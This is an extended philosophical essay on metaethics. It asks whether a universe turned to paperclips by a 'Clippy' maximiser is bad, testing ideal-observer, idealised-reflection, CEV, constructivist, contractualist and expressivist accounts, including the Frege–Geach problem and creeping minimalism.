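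Carlsmith calls the general view idealising subjectivism. It holds that something is valuable relative to an agent if and only if, and *because*, the agent would have suitable attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The "because" rules out the realist's explanation of any agreement, which is that reflection helps people discover how bad the paperclips already are.

### Firth's ideal observer

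In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that an ethical claim about something means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to a reference page from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every non-moral fact, can perceive or imagine everything at once ("omnipercipience"), and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made his explanation of what a moral fact is circular.

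These traits remove many of the reasons people have for rejecting the paperclips. A disinterested observer has no children to worry about and no favourite piece of music, so its reaction has to come mainly from the last trait, being normal. A normal human being who could vividly imagine every life in a flourishing future would presumably prefer that future to a universe without any lives. But an observer with Clippy's tastes could be just as well informed, impartial and consistent, and would prefer the paperclips. On Firth's theory, the paperclip universe is bad only if "normal" means normal for a human.

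Normal humans also vary. An observer who felt all the suffering that a future of trillions of people would contain might find it unbearable and think an empty universe better. Another might be moved more by the joy and prefer that future. Nothing on the list clearly rules out either observer, and it is very hard for anyone with a human imagination to guess which reaction would be typical. Since Firth's analysis refers to *any* ideal observer, if ideal observers disagreed, the paperclips would be neither good nor bad.

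If the observers do agree, the theory has an advantage over relativism. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory can explain genuine moral disagreement, because it ties moral claims to a mind without making them relative. A human who calls the paperclips bad and a Clippy that denies it are making claims about the same observer, so one of them is wrong. Calling an outcome bad in this sense is close to calling it bad without qualification.

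But a well-informed Clippy could avoid the mistake and still not care, just as it could under a fixed standard for "should". The theory also doesn't depend on whether people actually agree, since the paperclips would be bad even if every living person welcomed them. This seems to handle the drug case unless "normal" means whatever is typical at the time, because then the drug would change the observer along with everyone else.

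### Smith on what reason requires

Michael Smith wants moral claims to rest on something that no rational creature could dismiss. In his part of the 1989 symposium, he contrasts moral disagreement with disagreement over whether Turner or Pollock was the better painter. People can attribute a disagreement about painters to taste, but when they disagree about the importance of justice, they assume that at least one of them is mistaken.

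Smith also compares caring about justice with loving a city. The citizens who defended Leningrad during the siege could have listed the things they loved about it. Asked why those things mattered to them more than the attractions of Berlin, they could have answered only that they had grown up in Leningrad, and this wouldn't have troubled them. Smith thinks someone fighting for justice would rightly panic if she learned that her concern had no better justification. She could still dislike people who cared only about themselves, much as Smith dislikes people who grin constantly, but she could no longer think they were making a mistake.

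Smith analyses rightness in terms of what we would desire if we deliberated according to certain principles of reason, which apply to all rational creatures. His example is a principle of limited altruism, which says that if someone is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is desirable, at least when nothing outweighs it. He models this on the principle that if an end is desirable, so are the means to it. An agent who accepts that an end is desirable but has no desire for the means is irrational. If limited altruism is also a valid principle, an agent who knows that it can relieve someone's pain but has no desire to do so is irrational in the same way.

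Clippy is an obvious test of the claim, which Smith defended in later work, that fully rational agents would converge. If limited altruism is a principle of reason, Clippy violates it whenever it ignores a person in pain, so Clippy is not fully rational and its preference is no evidence against the claim. If there are no such principles, Smith says that all judgements of the form "this is right" would be strictly false, though he adds that we could respond by revising the concept of rightness, perhaps in a relativistic direction.

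Describing Clippy doesn't settle which of these is true. A believer in convergence will say that Clippy has a failure of reason that the description leaves out, and a sceptic will ask what the failure is. Smith resists the demand for a proof that doesn't rely on our own dispositions. We answer "12" when asked to add 7 and 5 because of dispositions we take for granted, and nobody concludes that arithmetic is arbitrary. But a Clippy that got such sums wrong would soon miscount its paperclips, while indifference to pain doesn't keep it from anything it wants. That seems a good reason to think the sceptic is right about Clippy, unless "rational" already includes caring about others.

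Even if limited altruism is valid, it is no reason to reject the outcome, because nobody in the paperclip universe is in pain. It would be a reason to reject a painful way of getting there. A negative utilitarian could fully accept the principle and still not mind the paperclips. Rational agents would converge on rejecting the outcome itself only if rationality also required something else, such as wanting there to be happy lives. Humans disagree about that much more than about whether to relieve pain.

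Convergence would also create a problem for the anti-realist. Suppose every rational agent would reject the paperclips because a valid principle rules them out, and that principle would be valid whatever anyone wanted. The anti-realist would then be relying on something very like a stance-independent fact to secure unanimity, and that fact would explain the badness at least as well as the unanimity does.

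### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal assumes less about what reason can achieve, since it concerns only humans and allows that they might not agree. He asks what we would wish if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were, and had grown up farther together. He includes growing up together because people influence one another, and he doesn't want to extrapolate the person someone would become by making all their decisions "alone in a padded cell".

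The condition that we be "more the people we wished we were" is meant to exclude desires that people would disown. In one example, Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred but rationalises it as protecting others. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and he would be horrified by the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

He then gives three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a wish at a short distance, need a long education before agreeing at a medium distance, and find the wish incomprehensible at a long distance.

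Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, when those wishes have little spread or muddle and face no strong disagreement. It increases when people care more intensely or have a more settled philosophy. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so coherence isn't decided by majority vote.

Coherence does not require unanimity, which helps a defender who has to account for a few per cent of dissenters. Their wishes could be outweighed without anyone having to call them perverse. But this raises the familiar problem of comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which the Pareto principle avoided. Whoever builds the procedure has to decide how strong one person's Clippy-like enthusiasm is compared with mild aversion in a thousand others.

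### Why "no" needs less agreement than "yes"

Yudkowsky thinks it should take less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. He requires less consensus as the range of futures people want to avoid gets smaller, and more as the range they want to steer into gets smaller. For example, suppose our unimaginably distant future selves would very probably attach a huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

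It makes sense to accept weaker evidence for ruling out a future than for bringing one about, partly because a mistaken veto tends to do much less harm than a mistaken choice. If there are a thousand possible futures, ruling one out leaves people 999 to choose from later, while bringing one about rules out the other 999.

The paperclip universe is close to an ideal case for a veto because it is a tiny part of the range of possible futures. Fred's objection to it also has a short distance, since he would agree with it as soon as somebody explained what paperclips were, and for most people the objection has little muddle (self-contradiction) or spread (unpredictability). A positive plan has none of these advantages. Humanity could meet Yudkowsky's standard for rejecting the paperclips while remaining very far from meeting it for any particular future, so the procedure can support calling an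 outcome bad even when it can't identify the best one.

By the same rule, ruling out "a universe without any conscious beings" should take more consensus than ruling out "a universe of paperclips", because the first covers far more possible futures. We would roughly expect this from the surveys, since people who want the paperclips prevented may still have mixed feelings about extinction.

While he was writing, Yudkowsky came to see these as rules for a pleasant place to live, but not necessarily for the starting procedure, because a system that required strong agreement for every change might leave humanity stuck with the programmers' first attempt. The general point about vetoes doesn't depend on his design and would also apply to a town council deciding whether to demolish a cathedral.

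### If humanity's wishes don't cohere

Where humanity's future choices are unpredictable, Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to leave the options open rather than guess. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it should put the question aside, call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down in a controlled way. The attempt to carry out humanity's volition must then "fail visibly and safely". The counterpart in a theory of badness would be that where reflection leaves people divided, nothing is good or bad in the relevant sense.

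He also considers the possibility that most people's wishes cohere around something nasty. If only 20% of humanity turned out to care about being nice, the other 80% might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, or might rewrite the procedure to leave the 20% out. He suggests that a "Last Judge" might look at the extrapolated result before the AI acts on it and answer only yes or no. A judge who vetoes the result must be applying some standard other than coherence, even if that standard is only their own horror at the result.

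The procedure starts from the humans alive when someone runs it, and they could then decide whether to include chimpanzees. This is a more practical way to decide who "nobody" covers than the ones a defender of the argument could offer. Yudkowsky doesn't claim it is morally neutral, however, and writes that the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision.

All this makes the proposal poor support for the grounding premise, and he didn't design it for that purpose. He says the result would have no moral authority and he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. An engineer can treat broad agreement as a safety measure, because it makes disastrous mistakes less likely, without believing that agreement makes anything good or bad.

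### Korsgaard and the value of humanity

Constructivists claim that attitudes make evaluative claims true. The central idea, according to Schwartz and Velasco (2019), is that normative claims are true because of our practical commitments as agents. Constructivists disagree about how far agents share these commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls the Kantian version the most ambitious, because it bases moral obligations on our nature as rational agents and so makes them binding on every rational being.

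Christine Korsgaard's argument for this version starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires. A person who notices that she wants something can ask whether the desire gives her a reason to act, and she needs an answer before she can act on reflection. Her answers come from what Korsgaard calls practical identities, such as being a mother, a doctor or somebody's friend. Each is optional to some extent. A doctor, for example, can give up medicine. But a person needs at least one practical identity, because without any she would have no reason to do anything.

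She needs such identities because she is human in Korsgaard's sense, a reflective creature that needs reasons. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, Korsgaard argues, she must also value the humanity that makes them matter. Korsgaard adds that reasons are public and, like the meanings of words, can't belong to one person alone, so anyone who values her own humanity is committed to valuing it in others.

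If the argument works, it gives anti-realists nearly everything they could want. Morality would depend on the standpoint of agents, but killing people to make paperclips would be unacceptable from every standpoint, so Clippy would be mistaken by its own standards. This would be a very strong kind of intersubjectivity.

Whether Korsgaard's argument applies to Clippy depends on whether Clippy reflects on its goal. If Clippy is only a very good planner with a fixed goal, it never asks whether its desire for paperclips gives it a reason to make them, and the argument starts from that question. Suppose instead that Clippy asks why it should make paperclips and answers that they are worth making. Korsgaard would say that it is treating its own choice as the source of their worth and so must value its power to choose. Clippy could reply that paperclips would be worth making whoever chose them, and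 that its own mind is only a useful tool. It plans to melt that mind down for the last few paperclips, so it doesn't seem to value its own agency in the way the argument requires.

Korsgaard would probably respond that Clippy can't avoid valuing its agency while it deliberates. The philosopher David Enoch objects to arguments of this kind that somebody could be content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks whatever commitment is supposed to come with agency. Clippy would presumably be content to be one. The step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everyone else's is at least as doubtful, because a reflective egoist can value his own power to choose without valuing other people's.

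Even a successful argument might not fully cover the paperclip universe. Valuing the humanity of people who exist gives Clippy a reason not to kill them. But if they have all died peacefully already, it is less clear that valuing humanity requires anyone to create more of it.

### Street's eccentrics

Sharon Street defends a constructivism inspired by David Hume. She agrees with Korsgaard that an agent's reasons depend on what follows from the agent's own standpoint, but she denies that having a standpoint commits an agent to anything in particular. What follows depends on the evaluative attitudes the agent happens to start with, which can differ greatly between agents.

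Street's test cases are what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics. One, from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a Caligula who aims to make others suffer as much as possible and whose attitudes are perfectly consistent and well informed. On Street's view, this Caligula has reason to torture people. Most people find that hard to accept, and many philosophers treat it as a refutation of her view. A commenter on the philosophy blog exapologist (2013) reports part of her reply, which seems to be that we should separate moral reasons from a person's overall reasons. We can then condemn Caligula morally without claiming that he has overlooked a reason of his own.

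Clippy is like Caligula, but without the cruelty. It has reason to make paperclips, and everything it does follows consistently from the values it started with. The paperclip universe conflicts with the starting values of nearly all humans, so the judgment that it is bad can be true from every human standpoint, or nearly every one. But this depends on what humans are like, and a fully coherent misanthrope would be an exception, as Caligula is.

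Her other case is Derek Parfit's man who cares about his pleasures and pains as anyone does, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, even if the man had made no factual mistake, and at first sight that is hard to dispute.

Street argues that the case looks different once we imagine it in detail. According to Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street considers two versions of the man. In one, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the operation he scheduled for that day. His earlier and later selves are then in conflict, almost as if someone else took over his body on Tuesdays. In the other, he stays indifferent even while the pain is happening, like a monk who detaches himself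 from the heat of burning coals. It is then no longer obvious that he suffers on Tuesdays, so scheduling pain for them isn't obviously foolish.

Chappell replies that the calm man is not really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon with no calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. His preference may depend on how pain feels to him, not on the day of the week. To test the effect of the day alone, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, in a machine that makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on the real Wednesday. If he picks the moderate suffering, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit thought.

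Chappell's version is a better test of Parfit's intuition. Street could accept that such a man has reason to choose the intense suffering, and say that he is so unlike any real person that our sense that he is irrational is weak evidence. That reply is consistent, but accepting it means giving up a judgement that many people hold more firmly than any theory about reasons.

But a verdict against the man who doesn't care about his suffering on Tuesdays wouldn't transfer straightforwardly to Clippy. The man cares about his suffering on the other six days, so his exception looks arbitrary. Clippy may be alien and dangerous, but it has no concern for suffering at all, so it isn't treating like cases differently by any standard it has. To show that Clippy is mistaken, we would need a requirement to care about suffering in the first place, which is the kind of requirement Smith was looking for.

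### Principles no one could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism contains a phrase that sounds very like the unanimity premise. He holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. We apply the test by comparing the complaints that different people could make. Someone who drowns has a much stronger complaint against a principle that lets bystanders walk on than a bystander has against one that requires them to get their shoes wet to save someone.

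A principle that permitted people to start a paperclip machine would clearly fail Scanlon's test. Everyone the machine killed could reasonably reject the principle, while forbidding the machine would burden its builders very little. A few enthusiasts wouldn't change this, because wanting the paperclips very much doesn't make an objection *reasonable*. Scanlon can therefore disregard the 7% without counting or weighing them.

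The result, however, is about wrongness. If some unforeseen physical process turned all matter into paperclips, the outcome would be the same, but nobody would have done anything wrong. The test is also less decisive when everyone has died peacefully before the machine starts. Scanlon lets people reject a principle only because of what it would mean for individuals, and by then no individuals are left for the machine to harm. He doesn't deny that outcomes can be bad for other reasons, but he doesn't use their badness to explain what people owe to one another.

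The word "reasonably" raises a further difficulty for an anti-realist. Scanlon takes facts about reasons as basic. He doesn't derive people's reasons for rejecting a principle from their desires, and he thinks people can be wrong about which reasons they have. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* notes that many readers regard John Rawls's theory of justice as a restricted constructivism that is compatible with realism. Scanlon's theory likewise constructs facts about wrongness from facts about reasons, which it doesn't try to construct. An anti-realist could use reasons that depend on attitudes instead, but would then have to ask again whether Clippy's objection to a ban on paperclip machines was reasonable.

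### Which kind of reflection counts

Scanlon can appeal to reasons that hold independently of what anyone wants, but someone who explains value by idealised attitudes can't. Carlsmith thinks this leaves them no neutral way to decide which kind of idealisation is right. He raises this objection even though he found idealising subjectivism attractive himself.

Clippy doesn't have this problem. Suppose its programmers wrote "maximise paperclips" in a part of its software that fixes its goal. They could then make it cleverer and better informed, leave that part alone, and be confident that its values hadn't changed. Humans have no separate part that fixes their goals. Their desires, habits and beliefs are tangled together, and idealisation is supposed to turn them into definite values. We can't require the process to preserve a person's true values, because on this view a person's true values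 are whatever the process produces.

Full information may not be a neutral standard. Carlsmith suspects that any being with full information about the world would be wildly unlike the person it started from. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, "galaxy Joe", whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, beyond saying that it is a bit like happiness, and he warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone mad.

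More information would also leave many conflicts unresolved. If someone can't decide which of two basic desires to give up given what she knows now, it isn't clear why knowing everything would help. The order in which she learns things could matter too. A novel might turn her into an egoist without containing anything false, and she would call the change brainwashing before reading it but growing up afterwards. Further conditions, such as empathy or a calm mood, would narrow the range of results, but they would also build values into the procedure. A preference for calm judgments over heated ones, for example, would itself need justifying.

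Each person's own attitudes may not settle which procedure to use for reflection. People are often as conflicted about how to reflect as about what to want, and some would choose to stop inquiring before they learned anything uncomfortable. Replying that they wouldn't choose this if they were more idealised is circular, like choosing a voting system by a vote under the best voting system.

We could instead require that people would endorse a procedure after going through it. Carlsmith objects that this rules out almost nothing. Someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips could well describe the experience as "seeing the light". The drugged people pass this test as easily as we do, so it gives no reason to favour either group. Adding more checks doesn't produce a natural stopping point either. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years are good, a hundred copies thinking for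 a billion years seem better, and so on without end.

### Whether the verdict survives

Carlsmith suggests that idealisation can still be useful if we tolerate a good deal of indeterminacy. He points out that some people really are bald, although nobody can say exactly how few hairs it takes. He thinks hardly any of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or maximising helium, so it would be a mistake for him to spend his resources on bricks, even if those selves disagreed about nearly everything else.

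A universe filled with paperclips may be bad on every reasonable account of "what people would want on reflection", just as a man with no hair is bald wherever we draw the line. If people would reject the paperclips whether they reflected for a week or a century, alone or together, it doesn't matter much which of these procedures we choose. This is probably the best case for saying that appealing to what people would want on reflection can support a verdict before we agree on how they should reflect.

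Deciding which procedures are reasonable is difficult. The drug, or a sufficiently skilled brainwasher, would lead to a different verdict. If we exclude those methods because they lead to paperclips, agreement among the remaining ones is guaranteed and tells us nothing. We would do better to exclude them for how they work. Carlsmith discusses the idea that a process is suspect if it could have persuaded someone of anything. That test would exclude the drug if a slightly different dose could have made people love staples. It would also exclude much of ordinary upbringing, because children become attached to whichever town they grow up in. So the test needs refining, and the refinements will depend on what people already think good reflection looks like.

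When Carlsmith asks Galaxy Joe whether his world of mirrors is conscious, Galaxy Joe says that the closest short answer is no. To people today, a universe full of unconscious mirrors looks hardly better than one full of paperclips. So some plausible kinds of reflection might lead to outcomes that we now reject for the same reasons we reject paperclips, though almost none lead to literal paperclips. We can therefore be much more confident that reflection procedures would agree that a universe of paperclips is bad than that any universe without minds is.

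What people agree on after reflection may also depend on who is reflecting. Carlsmith describes the possible selves of one person, and a negative utilitarian's possible selves might agree just as firmly that a painless end to everything would be better than the world as it is. Some of them might change their minds after imagining happy lives more vividly, while others might become surer after imagining the suffering more vividly. Nobody has an experiment that could show which would be more common, and stipulating that only those who change their minds have reflected properly would again decide the result in advance.

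Reflection may add very little for most people. Fred rejects the paperclips as soon as he understands what they are, because they would replace everything he cares about. Different ways of improving his thinking lead to the same verdict because they all start from what he cares about, which explains the verdict better than any particular method of reflection does. Idealisation would be most useful for people who don't already reject the paperclips, but their idealised attitudes are the hardest to predict with confidence.

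Even complete convergence wouldn't compel anyone to accept its result. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to defer to such a self, because what he would value under certain conditions is only another fact about him, and he still has to decide how to respond to it. Similarly, if someone proved that every human being would come to love the paperclips after a thousand years of careful thought, many people would try to prevent those thousand years of thought. They would already know where reflection leads, so their objection to the paperclips couldn't be a prediction about it.

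## Expressivism: calling it bad without describing a fact

Expressivists think that someone who calls the paperclip universe bad is expressing her opposition to it, not reporting it, much as a yawn expresses boredom without describing it. She isn't predicting anyone's attitudes either, if she would oppose the paperclips whatever she expected to want after a thousand years of thought. An anti-realist who takes this view can accept the conclusion of the argument from unanimity with complete conviction, but doesn't need unanimity to support it.

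### Ayer's version

In *Language, Truth and Logic*, Ayer (1936) starts by rejecting definitions of moral words in terms of what people feel. He argues that "good" can't mean "generally approved of", because someone can say without contradiction that some generally approved things are not good. The same test works against the thinnest reading of "bad", on which it means "rejected by everyone". If that reading were right, it would be contradictory to say that everyone rejects the paperclips but they aren't bad. That opinion may be odd, but someone who holds it isn't misusing the word.

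Ayer holds that a moral word adds nothing to the factual content of a sentence. It expresses a feeling and tends to arouse feelings in other people, sometimes with the force of a command. He distinguishes expressing a feeling from asserting that one has it. A person can express boredom by tone and gesture while talking about something else, without claiming to be bored. On this theory, the sentence "the paperclips are bad" is neither true nor false, so a speaker's aversion to them can't make it true, even if eight billion people share the aversion.

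Ayer accepts that, on his view, people who call thrift a virtue don't contradict people who call it a vice. He claims that apparent disputes about value are really disputes about facts, such as an agent's motives or the effects of an act. We argue about the facts hoping that our opponent will come to feel as we do, and this often works between people with a similar upbringing. It wouldn't work with Clippy, which already accepts every fact about the paperclip universe, including that it contains no joy. Ayer thinks that at that point we run out of arguments and resort to "mere abuse".

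Later expressivists kept Ayer's starting point but tried to recover what he had given up, especially truth, contradiction and reasoning about value.

### Blackburn's attitudes and Gibbard's plans

In *An Ethical Dialogue*, Simon Blackburn (2023) imagines a conversation between a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist, who gives Blackburn's own view. The realist complains that people who learned of the concentration camps needed the perpetrators to be *really* evil, not just to be able to call them evil. The quasi-realist agrees that they were really evil. For the quasi-realist, "evil" expresses revulsion, and "really" adds that this isn't open to debate, because anyone who doesn't share the revulsion forfeits our respect. People who dislike spinach don't usually demand that others dislike it too.

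The quasi-realist then accuses the realist of adding an unnecessary step. On this account, an expressivist is horrified by horrible deeds themselves, while the realist first consults a separate world of moral properties and is horrified by what he finds there. Similarly, someone who understands that the paperclip universe contains no children, friendship or music can be appalled without discovering a further property of badness. This objection is mainly a problem for non-naturalists, because a realist who thinks the badness consists in those absences can say that he adds no such step.

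Allan Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, gives plans the role that feelings had for Ayer. He proposes that thinking about what one ought to do is thinking about what to do, and that thinking about how one ought to feel is, in a stretched sense, planning how to feel. We can't choose our feelings, but they respond somewhat to our judgments. Suppose you take a piece of cake that I was hoping for, and I feel a flash of resentment. If I then reflect that you had as much right to it as I did, my resentment may subside. My judgment that resentment is unwarranted has then worked much like a plan not to resent you.

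For Gibbard, an act is morally wrong, roughly, if it warrants guilt in the person who did it and resentment in others. Like Scanlon's test, this doesn't cover a paperclip universe that arises by accident. But Gibbard also extends his account to preferences. It could naturally cover badness too, so that calling the outcome bad means planning to prefer the available alternatives, whether or not anybody is to blame.

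Someone can plan, in this sense, to do one thing while expecting to do another. Gibbard's example is a binge drinker who regrets his Saturday nights for the rest of the week and knows he will get drunk again. He still plans to stay away from alcohol, in the sense relevant to what he thinks he must do. Likewise, a weak-willed engineer might expect to take a bribe and start the paperclip machine, while sincerely judging that its product would be bad.

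Stating such a judgment doesn't report a plan either. In a later lecture, *Evolving Moral Knowledge*, Gibbard (2009) points out that "I must go" doesn't mean "I plan to go", since you could agree that I plan to go but deny that I must. Clippy could likewise agree that every human plans to prevent the paperclips and still deny that anybody should.

### Why unanimity isn't what makes it bad

Most expressivists would readily say that the paperclip universe is bad, but few would say that it is bad *because* everyone rejects it. On their view, the second claim is itself a moral claim, not a definition of "bad" or an account of what badness consists in. It expresses opposition to things on the ground that everyone rejects them.

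It is plausible that a few acts are wrong only because people object to them. In some community, returning a gift might be a serious insult, but it would be harmless if people stopped objecting to it. Somebody could think a paperclip universe is bad for the same reason, though most people who are asked why it would be bad will mention what is missing from it. Most people will likewise say that neglecting a child is wrong because of the child's needs, not because the neighbours disapprove. Expressivists can give the same answers, because their theory is about what people are doing when they call something bad, and it leaves open which features of the thing people should object to.

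An expressivist could still adopt the grounding premise as a commitment. Without qualification, she would have to oppose an outcome that everyone rejected only because of a false rumour. Restricting the commitment to well-informed rejection avoids that result, but she would still be opposing the paperclips out of respect for other people's opposition. That could motivate someone who has no view of her own about paperclips, but for everyone else it seems secondary.

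A single speaker can therefore call the outcome bad even if everyone else wants it. Lewis's dispositional theory also allows this, but only by letting her speak for people disposed as she is. On an expressivist view, she isn't speaking about a group, and she can say that the people who want the outcome are wrong. Blackburn discusses a disagreement over whether people ought to give 10% of their income to charity. He argues that a relativist who says each side has its own truth has avoided deciding whether people should give the money, rather than found a third answer.

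### "It would be bad even if we all came to want it"

The drug that makes everyone love paperclips is a problem for theories that define badness by our dispositions, but the quasi-realist treats it as another imagined case to judge. Someone who says "it would be bad even if we all came to want it" judges that imagined world by the attitudes she has *now*. She opposes what happens there, so she calls it bad. She doesn't need to consult the drugged people, just as she doesn't need to consult slaveholders before condemning slavery. Their enthusiasm is part of what she is judging, and may well make the outcome seem worse to her.

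Three claims about the drug sound similar:

- If we all came to want the paperclips, we would no longer call them bad.
- If we all came to want the paperclips, we would help to make them.
- If we all came to want the paperclips, they would no longer be bad.

The first two are plausible predictions about people. The third, that wanting the paperclips would make them acceptable, is a moral verdict, and a quasi-realist can reject it while accepting both predictions. Tracing moral judgments to attitudes doesn't commit expressivists to the third claim, as critics sometimes assume it does, because explaining why people make a judgment is different from saying what would make it correct.

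*Moral Sentimentalism in Counterfactual Contexts* describes a problem for the view that moral truths depend on emotional responses, namely that we are confident morality would stay the same if our sentiments changed. The quasi-realist avoids the problem by claiming only that moral *thinking* depends on emotional responses. This position also differs from fixing the word "bad" to our actual dispositions, which makes the sentence about the drug true because of a fact about our psychology. For the quasi-realist, the sentence isn't about our psychology at all.

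Whether this solves the problem or just lets the expressivist say the right words depends on what the objector wanted. The drugged people can still make the matching claim in favour of paperclips, and they would be expressing their attitudes just as sincerely. The quasi-realist will answer that they are wrong, but this answer expresses the opposition to paperclips again. This doesn't trouble Blackburn. When his realist asks who is to say which person is right, the quasi-realist replies, "we are!" He suspects that people who want more miss an authority that God was once supposed to provide. That might explain why realism appeals to them, but it isn't evidence that realism is false.

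An expressivist also has to explain how a person can doubt her own verdict. She may be firmly against the paperclips and still wonder whether she has overlooked something. According to James Lenman's review of Gibbard's *Reconciling Our Aims*, Gibbard's answer is that being confident that suffering matters means giving it weight in one's planning and being confident that one would still do so in ideal conditions for planning. Doubting a verdict would then mean suspecting that one would drop it in such conditions. Which conditions are ideal is itself a planning question, so no neutral procedure can settle it. That was a serious difficulty for people who hoped to define value by idealised attitudes. Gibbard doesn't need such a definition, but he can't offer the drugged people an independent check either.

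### The Frege–Geach problem

People don't only assert that things are bad. They also use the word in parts of sentences that assert nothing of the kind:

1. If the paperclip universe is bad, then building a machine that would bring it about is bad.
2. The paperclip universe is bad.
3. So building the machine is bad.

This argument is plainly valid. According to Ayer, someone who states the second premise expresses disapproval of the paperclips. But she can accept the first premise without disapproving of them, since it is only about what follows *if* they are bad. The words "the paperclip universe is bad" therefore can't express disapproval in the first premise. If they mean something different there, the argument is invalid in the same way as "if the bank is muddy, your shoes will get wet; the bank is a financial institution; so your shoes will get wet". Philosophers call this the Frege–Geach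 problem, after Peter Geach, who developed it from a point made by the logician Gottlob Frege.

This problem directly affects the argument from unanimity. Because the grounding premise is a conditional, someone can accept that an outcome would be bad if everybody rejected it, yet not disapprove of any particular outcome. An expressivist has to solve the problem even to say what a person who accepts the premise is thinking.

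Blackburn's realist objects that "if spinach is awful, then so is kale" makes sense, but "if boo to spinach" doesn't. The quasi-realist replies that people use conditionals to explore whether their attitudes fit together. A politician who thinks he must not lie but may break promises has what Blackburn calls a "fracture" in his attitudes. We can criticise it by saying that if lying is wrong, so is breaking promises. Similarly, someone who accepts both premises about the paperclips but has no objection to the machine has attitudes that don't fit together.

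A critic will point out that a fracture in someone's attitudes sounds like a moral failing, while accepting an argument's premises and denying its conclusion is a failure of logic. Gibbard's version of expressivism comes closer to explaining why it is a failure of logic. He treats a normative belief as ruling out certain combinations of plans and ordinary beliefs. In his example, someone who believes "either it's not yet noon or I must leave now" rules out thinking that noon has come while rejecting a plan to leave.

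For the paperclip argument, consider only people who have made up their minds about both the outcome and the machine. There are four combinations:

| Against the paperclips? | Against building the machine? | Premise that rules this out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Yes | No | The first |
| No | Yes | The second |
| No | No | The second |

Anyone who accepts both premises has ruled out every combination except being against both. That includes being against the machine, so the conclusion follows. The word "bad" contributes the same meaning to both premises, and someone still undecided can accept the first premise on its own.

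Expressivists still have to explain why it is a mistake to be in a state that one has ruled out. Two inconsistent beliefs can't both be true, but an expressivist can't begin by saying that about attitudes. One answer is that two inconsistent plans can't both succeed, since nobody can both build the machine and refrain from building it. This answer works less well for plans about what to feel, because people can have mixed feelings about almost anything.

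Carlsmith agrees with Gibbard that ethics is a general form of deciding what to do, but he is unsure why consistency should matter so much on that view. He considers three claims that many people find plausible: you mustn't let a child drown in front of you to keep an expensive suit dry, you may spend money on such a suit even though a donation could have saved a child far away, and the two cases don't differ in any way that matters morally. A realist will say that at least one must be false, while an anti-realist might be tempted to ignore the inconsistency. Carlsmith doesn't think it is enough to say that some people happen to like consistency, because in practice ethicists treat it as a strict requirement and not as one preference among many.

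Other quasi-realists take what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "fast track". "Slow track" quasi-realism tries to justify each kind of realist-sounding sentence separately, while the fast track first justifies calling moral sentences true or false. If "the paperclip universe is bad" can be true or false, it can appear after "if" like any other such sentence. But *Minimalism and quasi-realism* objects that somebody who simply holds an undemanding theory of truth gets this result more easily, without having to explain how attitudes behave in conditionals. No solution has won general acceptance. Gibbard's account at least shows that an expressivist can model ordinary inferences such as the one about the machine, though critics can reasonably say that it takes the idea of disagreeing with a plan for granted.

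### Creeping minimalism

On the undemanding theory of truth, called minimalism, to say it is true that the paperclip universe is bad is just to say that it is bad. An expressivist who is willing to say that the universe is bad can therefore call that claim true. *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism* (Akhlaghi, 2023) describes how expressivists extend this treatment to belief, properties and representation. On the extended treatment, a sentence expresses a belief if it can be true or false. The paperclip universe has the property of being bad if "the paperclip universe is bad" is true, and that sentence represents the universe as bad if it is true on condition that the universe is bad. Minimalists add that there is nothing more to truth, belief, properties or representation than this.

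Such an expressivist can use all the words that once seemed to belong to the realist. Both can say that the paperclip universe is bad, that this is true, that it is a fact, and that it would still be a fact if everyone wanted paperclips. It is then hard to say what they disagree about, a difficulty that Jamie Dreier named the problem of creeping minimalism in 2004.

The problem complicates the claim that the outcome is bad "even if moral realism is false". A quasi-realist can agree with realists that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, by which she means that she would oppose certain things whatever anyone felt about them. If she counts as an anti-realist, it can't be because of the sentences she accepts.

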